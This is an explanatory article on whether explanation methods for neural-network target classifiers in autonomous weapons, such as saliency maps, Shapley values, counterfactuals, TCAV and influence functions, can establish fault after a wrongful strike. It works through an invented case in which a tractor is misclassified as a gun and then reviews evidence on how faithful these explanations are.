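# Can explanations of a neural network's target choice establish who was at fault?

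## What must an investigator find out when a learned weapon hits the wrong object?

The International Committee of the Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*. The United Nations' Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons (the GGE on LAWS) uses nearly the same definition in its *Rolling text* (2025), a draft of elements for a future international instrument. There, such a weapon can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts as autonomous under this definition if a person set the target parameters beforehand.

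Most autonomous weapons in service do not use machine learning. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, gives the examples of anti-radiation missiles, which home on the radio signatures of radar stations, and close-in missile defences, which identify targets mainly by their speed and heading. If one of these hits the wrong object, an engineer can look up the rule it applied. Weapons that pick targets with a neural network are harder to investigate, because the network's behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from a rule someone wrote down.

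Learned weapons are already in use. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian experts believe an operator sent it towards the station and an onboard computer chose the final target, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. After a strike like this, an investigator will want to know why the network chose that target. Researchers have built software tools that offer explanations, but whether these help to establish who was at fault is disputed.

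### From the camera image to the strike

In the Red Cross description, sensors detect characteristics such as heat, shape or movement, and the system compares them with a target profile. In a weapon with a trained classifier, the profile is part of the network itself, so no one can print it out as a list.

The camera delivers an image, which to a computer is a grid of numbers for brightness and colour. The network turns that grid into one raw number for each class on a fixed list: tank, self-propelled gun, lorry, tractor and so on. A common last step, the softmax function, converts the raw numbers into scores:

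$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the raw number for class $k$ and $p_k$ is its score. The scores are positive and add up to 1, so the network has to divide that total among the classes on its list even when the object in view belongs to none of them.

Ordinary software then compares the score of each target class with a decision threshold, the score above which the system treats an object as a target. If a score exceeds the threshold and the other conditions hold (for example, the object is inside the permitted area and the time window is still open), the weapon engages.

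A score of 0.91 means a 91 per cent chance of being right only if the maker has checked the scores against known outcomes and corrected them, and only in conditions like those of the check. The threshold is not part of the network; people choose it. With a lower threshold, the system detects more real guns but also mistakes more other objects for guns. Wood assumes that a military acting in good faith will choose a conservative threshold, accepting more missed targets in order to have fewer false ones.

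### An invented case: the tractor

In this invented case, a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives on it, passes over farmland near a front line. The neural network that analyses its camera images gives a farm tractor a score of 0.91 as a "self-propelled gun", an artillery piece that moves on its own chassis. The score is above the threshold in force, 0.85, and the munition destroys the tractor and kills the driver. The last image and the settings survive because the munition transmitted them before impact, and the army holds an identical copy of the network's weights, the numbers set by training.

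The margin was thin. Under the softmax formula, the odds of "gun" against everything else are

$$\frac{p_{gun}}{1-p_{gun}} = \frac{e^{z_{gun}}}{\sum_{j \neq gun} e^{z_j}}$$

which comes to about 10.1 at a score of 0.91 and about 5.7 at 0.85. The natural logarithm of the ratio between them is 0.58. Any change in the scene that lowered the raw number for "gun" by a little more than 0.58, with the other raw numbers as they were, would have spared the tractor. A different camera angle might have done it.

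This investigator has better evidence than some. Hehir (2026) recounts in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that when journalists and others pressed the United States over civilian deaths in reported AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024, the Department of War answered that nobody could determine whether AI had played a part. An inquiry like that ends before anyone can examine a network.

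In the Zaporizhzhia case, Ukrainian officials said that the drone's Nvidia minicomputer was unencrypted, so experts could view the stored terrain images and examine code that showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack. (Meduza notes that the photographs in the Times article show the wreckage of two other drones, not the fatal one.) The target seems to have been propane tanks. But *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, published by The Insider, reports that the drone failed to get round a building and exploded nearby without reaching the tanks. If that is right, even a perfect account of how the network recognises propane tanks would not explain why the drone exploded where it did. An investigator has to establish that the classifier's output led to the harm before asking what produced that output.

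It also matters that the network in the tractor case was frozen. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* distinguishes static systems, which learn from fixed training data, from continual learners, which can keep updating after deployment. If the network had been a continual learner, the copy in the army's depot might no longer match the one that fired.

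### Why the weights do not read as reasons

With the image and the weights, the investigator can run the network again and get the same 0.91, along with every intermediate number. The first layer multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Each later layer does the same to the previous layer's results.

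An investigator can get a complete record of the network's arithmetic, but it is nearly useless for explaining why the weapon struck that object. A single weight need not represent "barrel" or "tracks", and its effect depends on the image and the other weights. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on military AI, describes millions of parameters so interwoven that tracing an input to an output can be "functionally impossible". That is fair as a statement about human understanding, but too strong as a statement about the arithmetic, which a computer traces every time the network runs. An investigator can find the reason for an anti-radiation missile's strike by reading the rule in its program, but can't find the reason for a learned weapon's strike by reading its weights.

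Wood distinguishes practical opacity, where a program has too many interacting parts for anyone to work through, from opacity in principle, where an engineer cannot fully track what the system learned or how it gets from data to output. Practical opacity hinders an investigator less than an operator, because the investigator has months rather than seconds. This fits Wood's wider conclusion that, for a weapon operating without human oversight, explanations have no value during the mission but can speed up troubleshooting after a mistake.

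These tools produce post-hoc explanations. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's output that a separate method produces afterwards, so it is not part of the model's own computation. It might be a heat map laid over the photograph of the tractor, or a much simpler model that imitates the network on images similar to this one. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) observes that this approach works on whichever kind of AI currently performs best, but that the explanation inherently differs from the way the system operates.

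A short explanation can also leave out too much. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) gives the example of an algorithm that weighs a million features, where any explanation a person can read will list only the few most important. If the tractor's score of 0.91 came from thousands of small contributions, a list of the top five could be accurate and still fail to account for the score.

An investigator who has the network's weights can at least choose from more methods. According to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), auditors who have only inputs and outputs cannot study a system's components separately, and their choice of inputs biases their results.

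### Three candidate causes

Suppose first that the weapon destroyed the tractor because of a design defect, a flaw in the data, training, testing or construction that existed before anyone used it. The maker's training photographs showed self-propelled guns mostly on ploughed earth, and tractors mostly on roads and in farmyards, so the network learned to treat ploughed earth as a sign of a gun. This is a spurious correlation, a link in the training data that does not hold in the world. The maker's tests used photographs from the same collection, so they did not reveal the flaw.

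Misuse means use outside the conditions, settings or purposes for which the system was tested and approved. In this version, the maker tested the munition and the army approved it at a threshold of 0.95. The unit found that it was failing to attack real guns, so an officer lowered the threshold to 0.85. The network behaved as it would have on the test range, but at the approved threshold its score of 0.91 would not have triggered an attack.

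The enemy may also have caused the error through adversarial deception, which means deliberately altering the scene or the training data to make the system misclassify. In this case, enemy soldiers had fixed a printed panel to the tractor's roof, with a pattern designed to raise the score for "gun". They wanted the other side to waste a munition and be blamed for killing a farmer. Homeland Security Newswire lists camouflage, deception and electronic warfare among the ways to distort what a military AI system observes.

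The score is 0.91 in every version, and more than one version can be true at once. If the same tractor on a tarmac road would have scored 0.60, and the officer also lowered the threshold, then the bad training data and the officer's change are each a but-for cause, a factor without which the harm would not have happened. The categories can also overlap. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) warns that small changes to an input may produce chaotic changes in output, and calls for validation that includes adversarial conditions. If the enemy used a cheap printed panel to make the weapon classify a tractor as a gun, the enemy deceived the weapon, but the maker may also have failed to test it properly.

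It is also possible that nobody did anything wrong. Holland Michel (2021) argues in *Known Unknowns*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, that autonomous systems cannot always be expected to perform in the field exactly as they did in testing, and that some failures are inevitable and impossible to anticipate. Even a well-made classifier that is used carefully will sometimes be wrong, so the misclassification of one tractor does not by itself prove a defect.

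### What produced the score, and who breached a standard

The question "why did it fire?" can be about causes or fault. To find the causes, an investigator must establish what in the image and the network produced the output of 0.91, and which settings turned that output into a strike. Fault means that a person, company or state breached a standard it was bound to meet, with whatever state of mind that standard requires.

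An investigator can correctly explain why the network chose a target and still not know who was at fault. Suppose the investigator proves that most of the tractor's score came from ploughed earth. The maker may have known that the network relied on ploughed earth and said nothing, or it may have had no way of knowing. Or it may have warned the army in writing, and the army may have bought the munition anyway and sent it over farmland in the ploughing season. The finding about the network is the same in all three cases, but the finding about fault is different in each. To tell them apart, the investigator needs contracts, test reports and orders.

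If a settings log shows that an officer lowered the threshold from 0.95 to 0.85 without authority, the investigator has found a breach. The investigator can link it to the death without knowing why the network produced a score of 0.91, because that score passes the new threshold but not the old one.

Fault does not have to lie with a single person. *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* (2024) describes the many people, decisions and technologies that lead to a use of force, and accountability can succeed or fail at each of them. The kind of responsibility also matters. Pacholska (2022) argues in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* that some military AI raises conceptual hurdles for individual responsibility but no unique issue for state responsibility.

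Diplomats have so far asked for investigations but not explanations. Under the December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS, responsibility cannot pass to machines, and states must have effective internal mechanisms to investigate incidents that may involve violations of the laws of war. The draft does not require anyone to be able to explain a network's output. The campaign Stop Killer Robots has asked for wording on traceability and explainability to be restored. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that in November states agreed to spend two years developing an instrument, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

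### The two claims in dispute

Geopolitical Hub's *Black Box paradox* argues that nobody can meaningfully assess responsibility without being able to reconstruct why an autonomous system chose its target. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, also describes many AI-enabled weapons as black boxes and argues that laws written for human decisions fail to cover them.

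The argument depends on two premises, that no one can recover the network's reasons and that no one can assign fault without them. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) offers support for the second. It argues that because courts weigh intent and explanations when they assess guilt, it must be possible to trace an AI system's reasoning when it causes harm. But a court asks about the defendant's intent because the defendant is on trial, and the investigator in the tractor case is not trying the network. The relevant intentions are those of the engineer who chose the photographs and the officer who changed the threshold, and the investigator can question both in the ordinary way. The settings log is already one counterexample to the second premise, though it is harder to say how many cases resemble it.

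Some argue the opposite, that explanation tools remove the difficulty. *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Salmanowitz, 2018) made an early version of this argument when DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was about to assess the first phase of its explainable AI programme. In that paper's account, operators would test a weapon in simulation, review its explanations and then decide which tasks to delegate to it. If something went wrong, responsibility could be traced to whoever had made that decision. *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, by the disarmament organisation Article 36, makes a related argument that legally requiring a weapon's workings to be intelligible would make judgements about its use easier.

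Salmanowitz made her argument conditional on the success of DARPA's programme and others like it. Her argument also depends on when the explanation appears. If the army's approving officer had seen, before deployment, a heat map that highlighted the ploughed earth and not the tractor, that map would be evidence of what the officer knew. An investigator who produces the same map after the strike learns, at best, something about the network.

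## What do saliency maps, surrogate models and other methods compute?

A heat map like that one is a saliency map, which marks the pixels a method scores as important to the output. Saliency maps are one form of feature attribution, meaning any method that divides a model's output score among parts of its input. Other methods look for a changed photograph that would have scored differently, test whether an idea such as "ploughed earth" affects the network, or trace the output back to training photographs. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) separates local explanations, which concern one output, from global explanations, which describe how a model behaves in general. Most of the methods below are local because the investigator in the invented tractor case has to explain the output for one image.

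### Gradient maps and integrated gradients

If the investigator makes one pixel of the tractor photograph slightly brighter and runs the network again, the raw number for "gun" rises or falls a little. The rate of that change is the pixel's gradient. A computer can find the gradients of all the pixels in one pass by working backwards through the network's arithmetic. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned these gradients into a saliency map:

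$$M_{ij} = \left|\frac{\partial z_{gun}}{\partial x_{ij}}\right|$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the brightness of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, and $z_{gun}$ is the raw number for "gun". For colour images, the method keeps the largest of the three colour channels' values. It uses the raw number because the softmax score for one class can also rise when the raw numbers for other classes fall.

A gradient map shows the pixels where a small change would alter the output most. This sensitivity can differ greatly from how much each pixel contributed to the output. Taking the absolute value of the gradient also removes its sign, so a bright patch may have counted for or against the label "gun".

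*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example in which the gradient misses an input's effect on the output. The function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$ rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient method gives $x$ no credit, even though changing $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, needs a baseline, which is whatever a method puts in place of a part of the image when it "removes" that part. For photographs they suggest a black image. The computer fades the photograph in from black in small steps, finds each pixel's gradient at every step, averages those gradients, and multiplies the average by the difference between the pixel's real value and its baseline value:

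$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

$F$ is the score, $x$ the photograph, $x'$ the baseline and $\alpha$ the position along the fade. Sundararajan and colleagues report that the method needs only 20 to 300 calls to the network, and they prove that the values it assigns to the pixels add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. If the black image scores about 0 for "gun", the values for the tractor photograph add up to about 0.91, and the investigator can read each one as a share of the score.

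Those shares depend on the baseline. With a black baseline, a pixel that is already black in the photograph gets exactly zero, because the first factor in the formula is zero. This happens even if the network responded to the pixel's darkness, as it could with a shadow. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, illustrates the dependence with the function $f = x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1). Each input gets ½ when the baseline is (0, 0), but the first gets 0 and the second gets 1 when it is (1, 0), and both results are correct for their baselines. For the tractor, an investigator could use a black image or a blurred copy of the scene as the baseline, and the network does not determine which is right.

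### Grad-CAM

Convolutional networks, a common type for images, slide small filters across the picture. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid recording how strongly the filter responded at each place. Filters in later layers tend to respond to larger patterns, such as parts of objects. Grad-CAM, a method from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, builds its heat map from the last of these layers. It first gives each feature map $A^k$ a weight, which is the average gradient of the raw number for "gun" over the $Z$ cells of the grid. Then it adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero:

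$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_{gun}}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \max\left(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\right)$$

The heat map $L$ marks where patterns that push the network towards "gun" appeared. The last step removes evidence against "gun". The map is also coarse. In two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid was 14 by 14, so on a photograph 224 pixels wide each cell would cover 16 by 16 pixels. If the tractor were small in the frame, one cell might contain both a wheel and the ground under it.

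Grad-CAM separates classes better than some finer-grained methods. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, two pixel-level methods each gave nearly the same map for "cat" as for "dog", whereas Grad-CAM highlighted only the animal named. The investigator could therefore compare Grad-CAM's maps for "gun" and "tractor" on the same photograph.

### Covering parts of the image

An investigator can also cover part of the photograph, run the network again and see how far the score falls. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) used this occlusion test to find which parts of a scene mattered for classification. The investigator only needs to be able to submit images and read the scores, without access to the weights.

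Later versions differ in how they choose what to cover. RISE applies many random masks and averages the results. *What You See is What You Classify* (Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues, 2022) instead trains a second network to draw the mask. This network is rewarded when the visible part alone still produces the right class and the hidden part gives the classifier no evidence for any class. It is fast once trained, but training it requires the classifier's training data and gradients, and an investigator would have to check this second learned system too.

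For the tractor, suppose the investigator cuts the photograph into three parts, the vehicle (T), the background (B) and the shadow (S), and paints the removed parts black. There are eight possible combinations. The invented scores for "gun", rounded to two decimals, are:

| Visible parts | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00 |
| T | 0.30 |
| B | 0.40 |
| S | 0.05 |
| T and B | 0.80 |
| T and S | 0.40 |
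| B and S | 0.50 |
| All | 0.91 |

Covering only the vehicle lowers the score by 0.41, covering only the background by 0.51, and covering only the shadow by 0.11. Those drops add up to 1.03, more than the whole score. The parts reinforce one another, so a simple occlusion test counts some of the effect more than once.

### LIME and other surrogate models

A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one, near one input or overall, and read in its place. The best-known local version is LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. For an image, the software divides the picture into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of them, and records the network's score for each altered image. It gives more weight to altered images that are closer to the original, and then fits a linear model, in which each visible patch adds or subtracts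 a fixed amount. In symbols, LIME picks the simple model $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

where $f$ is the network, $z$ is an altered image and $z'$ is the list of patches left visible in it. $D$ measures the distance from the original photograph $x$, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The term $\Omega$ keeps the model short, usually by limiting the number of patches it may use.

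The eight tractor scores are enough for a miniature version, with black paint in place of grey. Let each covered part halve an image's weight, so the full photograph counts 1 and the all-black image counts ⅛. The best-fitting linear model is then

$$g = -0.065 + 0.382\,T + 0.482\,B + 0.099\,S$$

where each letter is 1 if the part is visible and 0 if it is not. For the real photograph it gives 0.898, slightly under the network's 0.91. If the investigator chose a different rule for the weights, the coefficients would change too.

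LIME estimates how much each patch adds to the score, on average, in images similar to this one. Ribeiro and colleagues describe two limits. If the network is far from linear even for images close to the photograph, no linear model will be faithful to it, although the size of the fitting error gives some warning. Showing and hiding patches also can't explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone covers the whole picture. A gun classifier that reacted to haze over the whole picture would raise the same difficulty.

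Engineers can also train a surrogate, such as a decision tree, on the network's outputs to describe its overall behaviour. That description may be wrong about the one photograph in dispute.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Here the players are parts of the image and the payoff is the score. The calculation starts from the all-black image, uncovers the parts one at a time, and records how much each adds to the score. Because that amount depends on the order, the calculation covers every order and averages the amounts for each part.

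| Order of uncovering | T adds | B adds | S adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, B, S | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| T, S, B | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| B, T, S | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| B, S, T | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| S, T, B | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| S, B, T | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.362 | 0.462 | 0.087 |

Before rounding, the averages add up to exactly 0.91. The background gets about half of the score and the vehicle about 40 per cent. The general formula gives the same result without listing the orders:

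$$\phi_i = \sum_{A \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|A|!\,(n-|A|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(A\cup\{i\}) - v(A)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ parts, $A$ is any set of parts that leaves out part $i$, and $v(A)$ is the score when only the parts in $A$ are visible. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in $A$ come before $i$. In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) divided radar images of military vehicles into the same three parts. They used random noise as the baseline, partly because shadows in those images are already dark.

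In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed that LIME, Shapley values and several other methods all explain a score with the same kind of linear model. They also proved that only Shapley values meet three conditions together: the shares must add up to the real score, a missing part must get a share of zero, and a part's share must not fall if the network changes so that the part adds at least as much as before in every combination. The miniature LIME model above breaks the first condition, since it gives 0.898 instead of 0.91. Lundberg and Lee also found the weights that make a LIME-style fit produce Shapley values. With three parts, the six partly covered images get equal weight, and the fit must match the scores of the full and all-black images exactly. Fitting the eight tractor scores this way gives 0.362, 0.462 and 0.087 again.

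The proof assumes a definition of "removed", which people have to choose. An investigator could paint a part black, fill it with pieces of other photographs, or fill it only with content that plausibly goes with the visible parts. Sarpong and Commey note that the second and third choices agree only when the parts are statistically independent. In the design-defect version of the tractor case, guns mostly appeared on ploughed earth in the training photographs, so vehicle and background were not independent, and the choice could matter a good deal. Exact calculation also requires $2^n$ scores for $n$ parts, or eight for three parts, and according to the survey it is practical only up to about 20 parts. Beyond that, software has to estimate the values from samples.

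Even the axioms do not settle how to divide credit among inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the point (1, 3), with (0, 0) as the baseline. Integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$, the smaller input, which limits the result, while the Shapley method gives each input half. They concede that the choice between the two is somewhat subjective.

Shapley values also do not show whether a part of the image was a but-for cause of the strike. The shadow has the smallest share, 0.087, but with only the shadow painted black, the score is 0.80, below the threshold of 0.85, and the munition would not have attacked. Painting only the vehicle or only the background black would also have prevented the attack. On these invented numbers, all three parts are therefore but-for causes of the strike, if a black patch is a fair stand-in for their absence.

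### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is a changed input, close to the real one, that would have produced a different output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, developed the idea for people affected by automated decisions. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and states that it would have offered the loan at an income of £45,000. For the tractor, the task is to find the closest image $x'$ whose score does not exceed the threshold:

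$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \le 0.85$$

The closest image depends on how the investigator defines the distance $d$. If $d$ adds up differences between pixels, the closest image may look identical to the original, with thousands of pixels altered by amounts too small to see. That result would be true of the network but almost no help to an inquiry. If the investigator searches only among realistic scenes, the closest image might show the same tractor on a tarmac road, with the invented score of 0.60 used earlier. Wachter and colleagues expect that several different counterfactuals will often be more useful than the single closest one. For example, a different camera angle might also have spared the tractor, so a report that mentioned only the road would make the background look more decisive than it was.

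The method needs no knowledge of the network's internal workings and addresses but-for causes more directly than a heat map does. But it covers only the changes that someone thought to include in the search. A search over images holds the threshold fixed, so it cannot show what would have happened if the officer had left the threshold at 0.95.

### Concept-based methods

Investigators don't think in terms of pixels and patches. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), concept-based methods aim to answer questions such as "Which concept mattered more?" The standard method is TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017).

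To test the concept "ploughed earth", the investigator collects photographs of ploughed earth and a set of random photographs; in some of their experiments, Kim and colleagues used about 30 images found with a search engine. The computer runs both sets through the network and records the intermediate numbers at one layer $l$. A simple linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets, and the direction that leads from the random photographs towards ploughed earth is the concept vector $v$. The next step is to measure, for an image $x$, whether moving the layer's numbers slightly in that direction raises the raw number for "gun":

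$$S(x) = \nabla h_{gun}(f_l(x)) \cdot v$$

Here $f_l(x)$ stands for the layer's numbers and $h_{gun}$ for the rest of the network, from that layer to the raw number for "gun". The TCAV score is the fraction of all photographs labelled "gun" for which $S(x)$ is positive. It doesn't depend on the size of each effect, so if 90 out of 100 were positive, the score would be 0.9 even if all 90 effects were tiny.

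Any set of photographs will produce a vector, even if that vector is meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random photographs, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. Their results on two widely used image networks included a link between the colour red and fire engines.

TCAV gives a global explanation of how the network treats photographs of guns, but the inquiry concerns one photograph of a tractor. The investigator can calculate $S(x)$ for that photograph alone, but without the check across many images. TCAV also cannot reveal a concept that nobody thought to test.

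### Training-data attribution

The methods so far take the finished network as given, whereas training-data attribution looks for the training examples that mattered to an output. Ideally, the maker would remove one photograph from the training set, retrain the network from scratch, and compare the new score for the tractor with the old one. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) calls this counterfactual effect the gold standard, but retraining for every example is infeasible.

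The usual shortcut is the influence function, a tool from statistics that Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied to modern machine learning. It estimates how the weights would shift if one training photograph counted slightly more, and then how that shift would affect the output in question. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) defines a score for each training example $i$ that, apart from a final rescaling, amounts to

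$$I_i = \nabla_\theta L(x, \text{gun})^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(x_i, y_i)$$

The loss $L$ measures how far the network's output is from a given label. The weights are $\theta$, the training photograph is $x_i$ and its label is $y_i$, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. A positive score means that without this photograph the network would probably have been less confident that the tractor was a gun.

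If the photographs at the top of the list mostly showed guns on ploughed earth, the investigator would have a lead on where the network's dependence came from. Accurate attribution can also identify mislabelled or poisoned training data, according to *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025), which would matter if the enemy had tampered with the photographs. The scores are approximations, and Koh and Liang acknowledge that the theory breaks down for models like deep networks, though they still found the estimates useful. *Concept Influence* (2026) describes another approach, which is to retrain the model on many subsets of the data and fit a simple model that predicts the retrained model's output from the subset it was trained on.

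Access is the main practical obstacle. In the tractor case, the army has the weights, but the photographs are with the maker. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) notes that whether an outsider can do this work depends largely on what the developer discloses.

### What an investigator cannot read off any of these outputs

Even if the background's share of 0.462 is accurate, it doesn't show why the network learned to depend on ploughed earth. The maker may have collected photographs carelessly, an enemy may have planted some of them, or self-propelled guns in that region may really spend most of their time in fields. A heat map would look the same in each case. Training-data attribution comes closest to explaining the dependence because it can identify the photographs that influenced the network, but it can't show who chose them or what that person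 knew.

None of the outputs shows whether it was reasonable to field the weapon either. The Shapley calculation uses one photograph and seven altered copies of it. Judging the decision to field the weapon requires knowing how often the network mistakes tractors for guns over farmland. A network that bases half of a score on the background might still make fewer mistakes than the alternative.

The outputs also do not show who set the threshold. Of the methods above, only the counterfactual search uses the threshold, and it takes the number as given. The others work on the network, and the weapon's software applies the threshold only after the network has produced its score, so each heat map would have been identical with the threshold at 0.95.

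Sarpong and Commey stress that most attribution methods do not measure what would happen if someone changed a feature in the world, and Fresz and colleagues likewise class most explanation methods as non-causal. Painting the tractor's background black and running the network again is a real experiment, but it shows only how the network responds to that altered image, not how it would have scored a tractor on grass, because no field looks like a black patch. Separate experiments test whether the methods describe even the network correctly.

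The table sets out the access each method needs. "Queries" means submitting images and reading the scores.

| Method | Access needed | Question answered |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | Weights | Which pixels would change the output most if someone altered them slightly? |
| Integrated gradients | Weights | How much of the score does each pixel account for, compared with a chosen baseline image? |
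| Grad-CAM | Weights, including the internal feature maps | Where in the image did patterns that favour this class appear? |
| Occlusion | Queries | How far does the score fall if this part is covered? |
| LIME | Queries | Which patches raise or lower the score in images similar to this one? |
| Shapley values | Queries | What does each part add to the score, averaged over all orders of adding the parts? |
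| Counterfactual explanation | Queries; weights speed up the search | What is the smallest change to the image that would have led to a different output? |
| TCAV | Weights, and example images of the concept and the class | For what fraction of a class's images does this concept push the network towards the class? |
| Training-data attribution | Weights and training data | Which training examples made this output more or less likely? |

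## How often do these explanations misdescribe the network?

An explanation's faithfulness is how closely it matches what the model computed, not how convincing it looks to people. A heat map of the tractor photograph might highlight the exhaust pipe, which a tired soldier could also have mistaken for a gun barrel. That map would look sensible even if the network had responded mainly to the ploughed earth. A map that highlighted bare soil would look like a fault in the explanation method, but it could accurately describe a badly trained network. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Back to the Baseline* that attribution methods invite confirmation bias, because a map can be easy to understand and still mislead people about the model.

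Faithfulness is hard to measure because there is usually no known right answer to compare an explanation with. If a model's score is $3x_1 + x_2$, anyone can see how much each input counts, but nobody can read this directly from a deep network. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that someone who already knew which pixels mattered would not need a method to estimate them. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, and their tests often disagree. As a result, there is no single error rate for saliency maps, although some methods fail so plainly that an investigator shouldn't use them.

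### Destroying what the network learned

If a heat map reflects what a network learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps at each stage with the original maps. Second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of the wrong labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. If its maps still look like those of a properly trained network, they cannot show how the trained network tells one class from another.

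Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed, as they should, when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's layers. Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same however many layers they randomised. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backprop and Grad-CAM maps together. They also ran an edge detector, which uses neither a model nor training data, and its pictures looked strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps. On the tractor photograph, Guided Backprop would probably draw a crisp outline of the vehicle whether or not the network had learned anything about vehicles.

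Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After the researchers randomised several blocks of the network, the bird in the test photograph was still recognisable in the map, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. But when they also considered whether each pixel counted for or against the label, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The method multiplies an average gradient by the pixel's own value, so the photograph remains visible in the map even when the gradients are meaningless. An investigator who printed only absolute values would discard the signs, the part of the map that depended most on the network.

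Passing these tests is weak evidence that a method describes the network correctly. A program that turned the network's weights into random speckle would also pass, because the speckle would change with the weights. Failing is more informative, because a method that fails can't be used to answer any question about this particular network.

### Deleting the important pixels

A more demanding test is to delete the pixels that a map ranks highest and measure how far the network's performance falls. If the map is right, deleting those pixels should lower performance more than deleting others. But an image with missing pixels is unlike any the network was trained on, and performance may fall for that reason alone.

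Hooker and colleagues measured how large this side effect can be, using ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network was 76.68 per cent accurate on intact photographs. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of each photograph with a constant value, accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. But a network trained from scratch on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. The damaged photographs therefore still contained most of the information, and accuracy fell mainly because they were unlike the images the first network was trained on.

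They therefore proposed a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). For each explanation method, they ranked the pixels of every training and test image, replaced the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent with the average colour, and trained five new networks on the result. If a method ranks pixels well, accuracy should fall steeply even after retraining. They first checked the test on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information. A ranking that put those four last, the worst possible answer, still seemed to do well without retraining. With retraining, accuracy held until 75 per cent of the features had been removed, which correctly showed that the ranking was useless.

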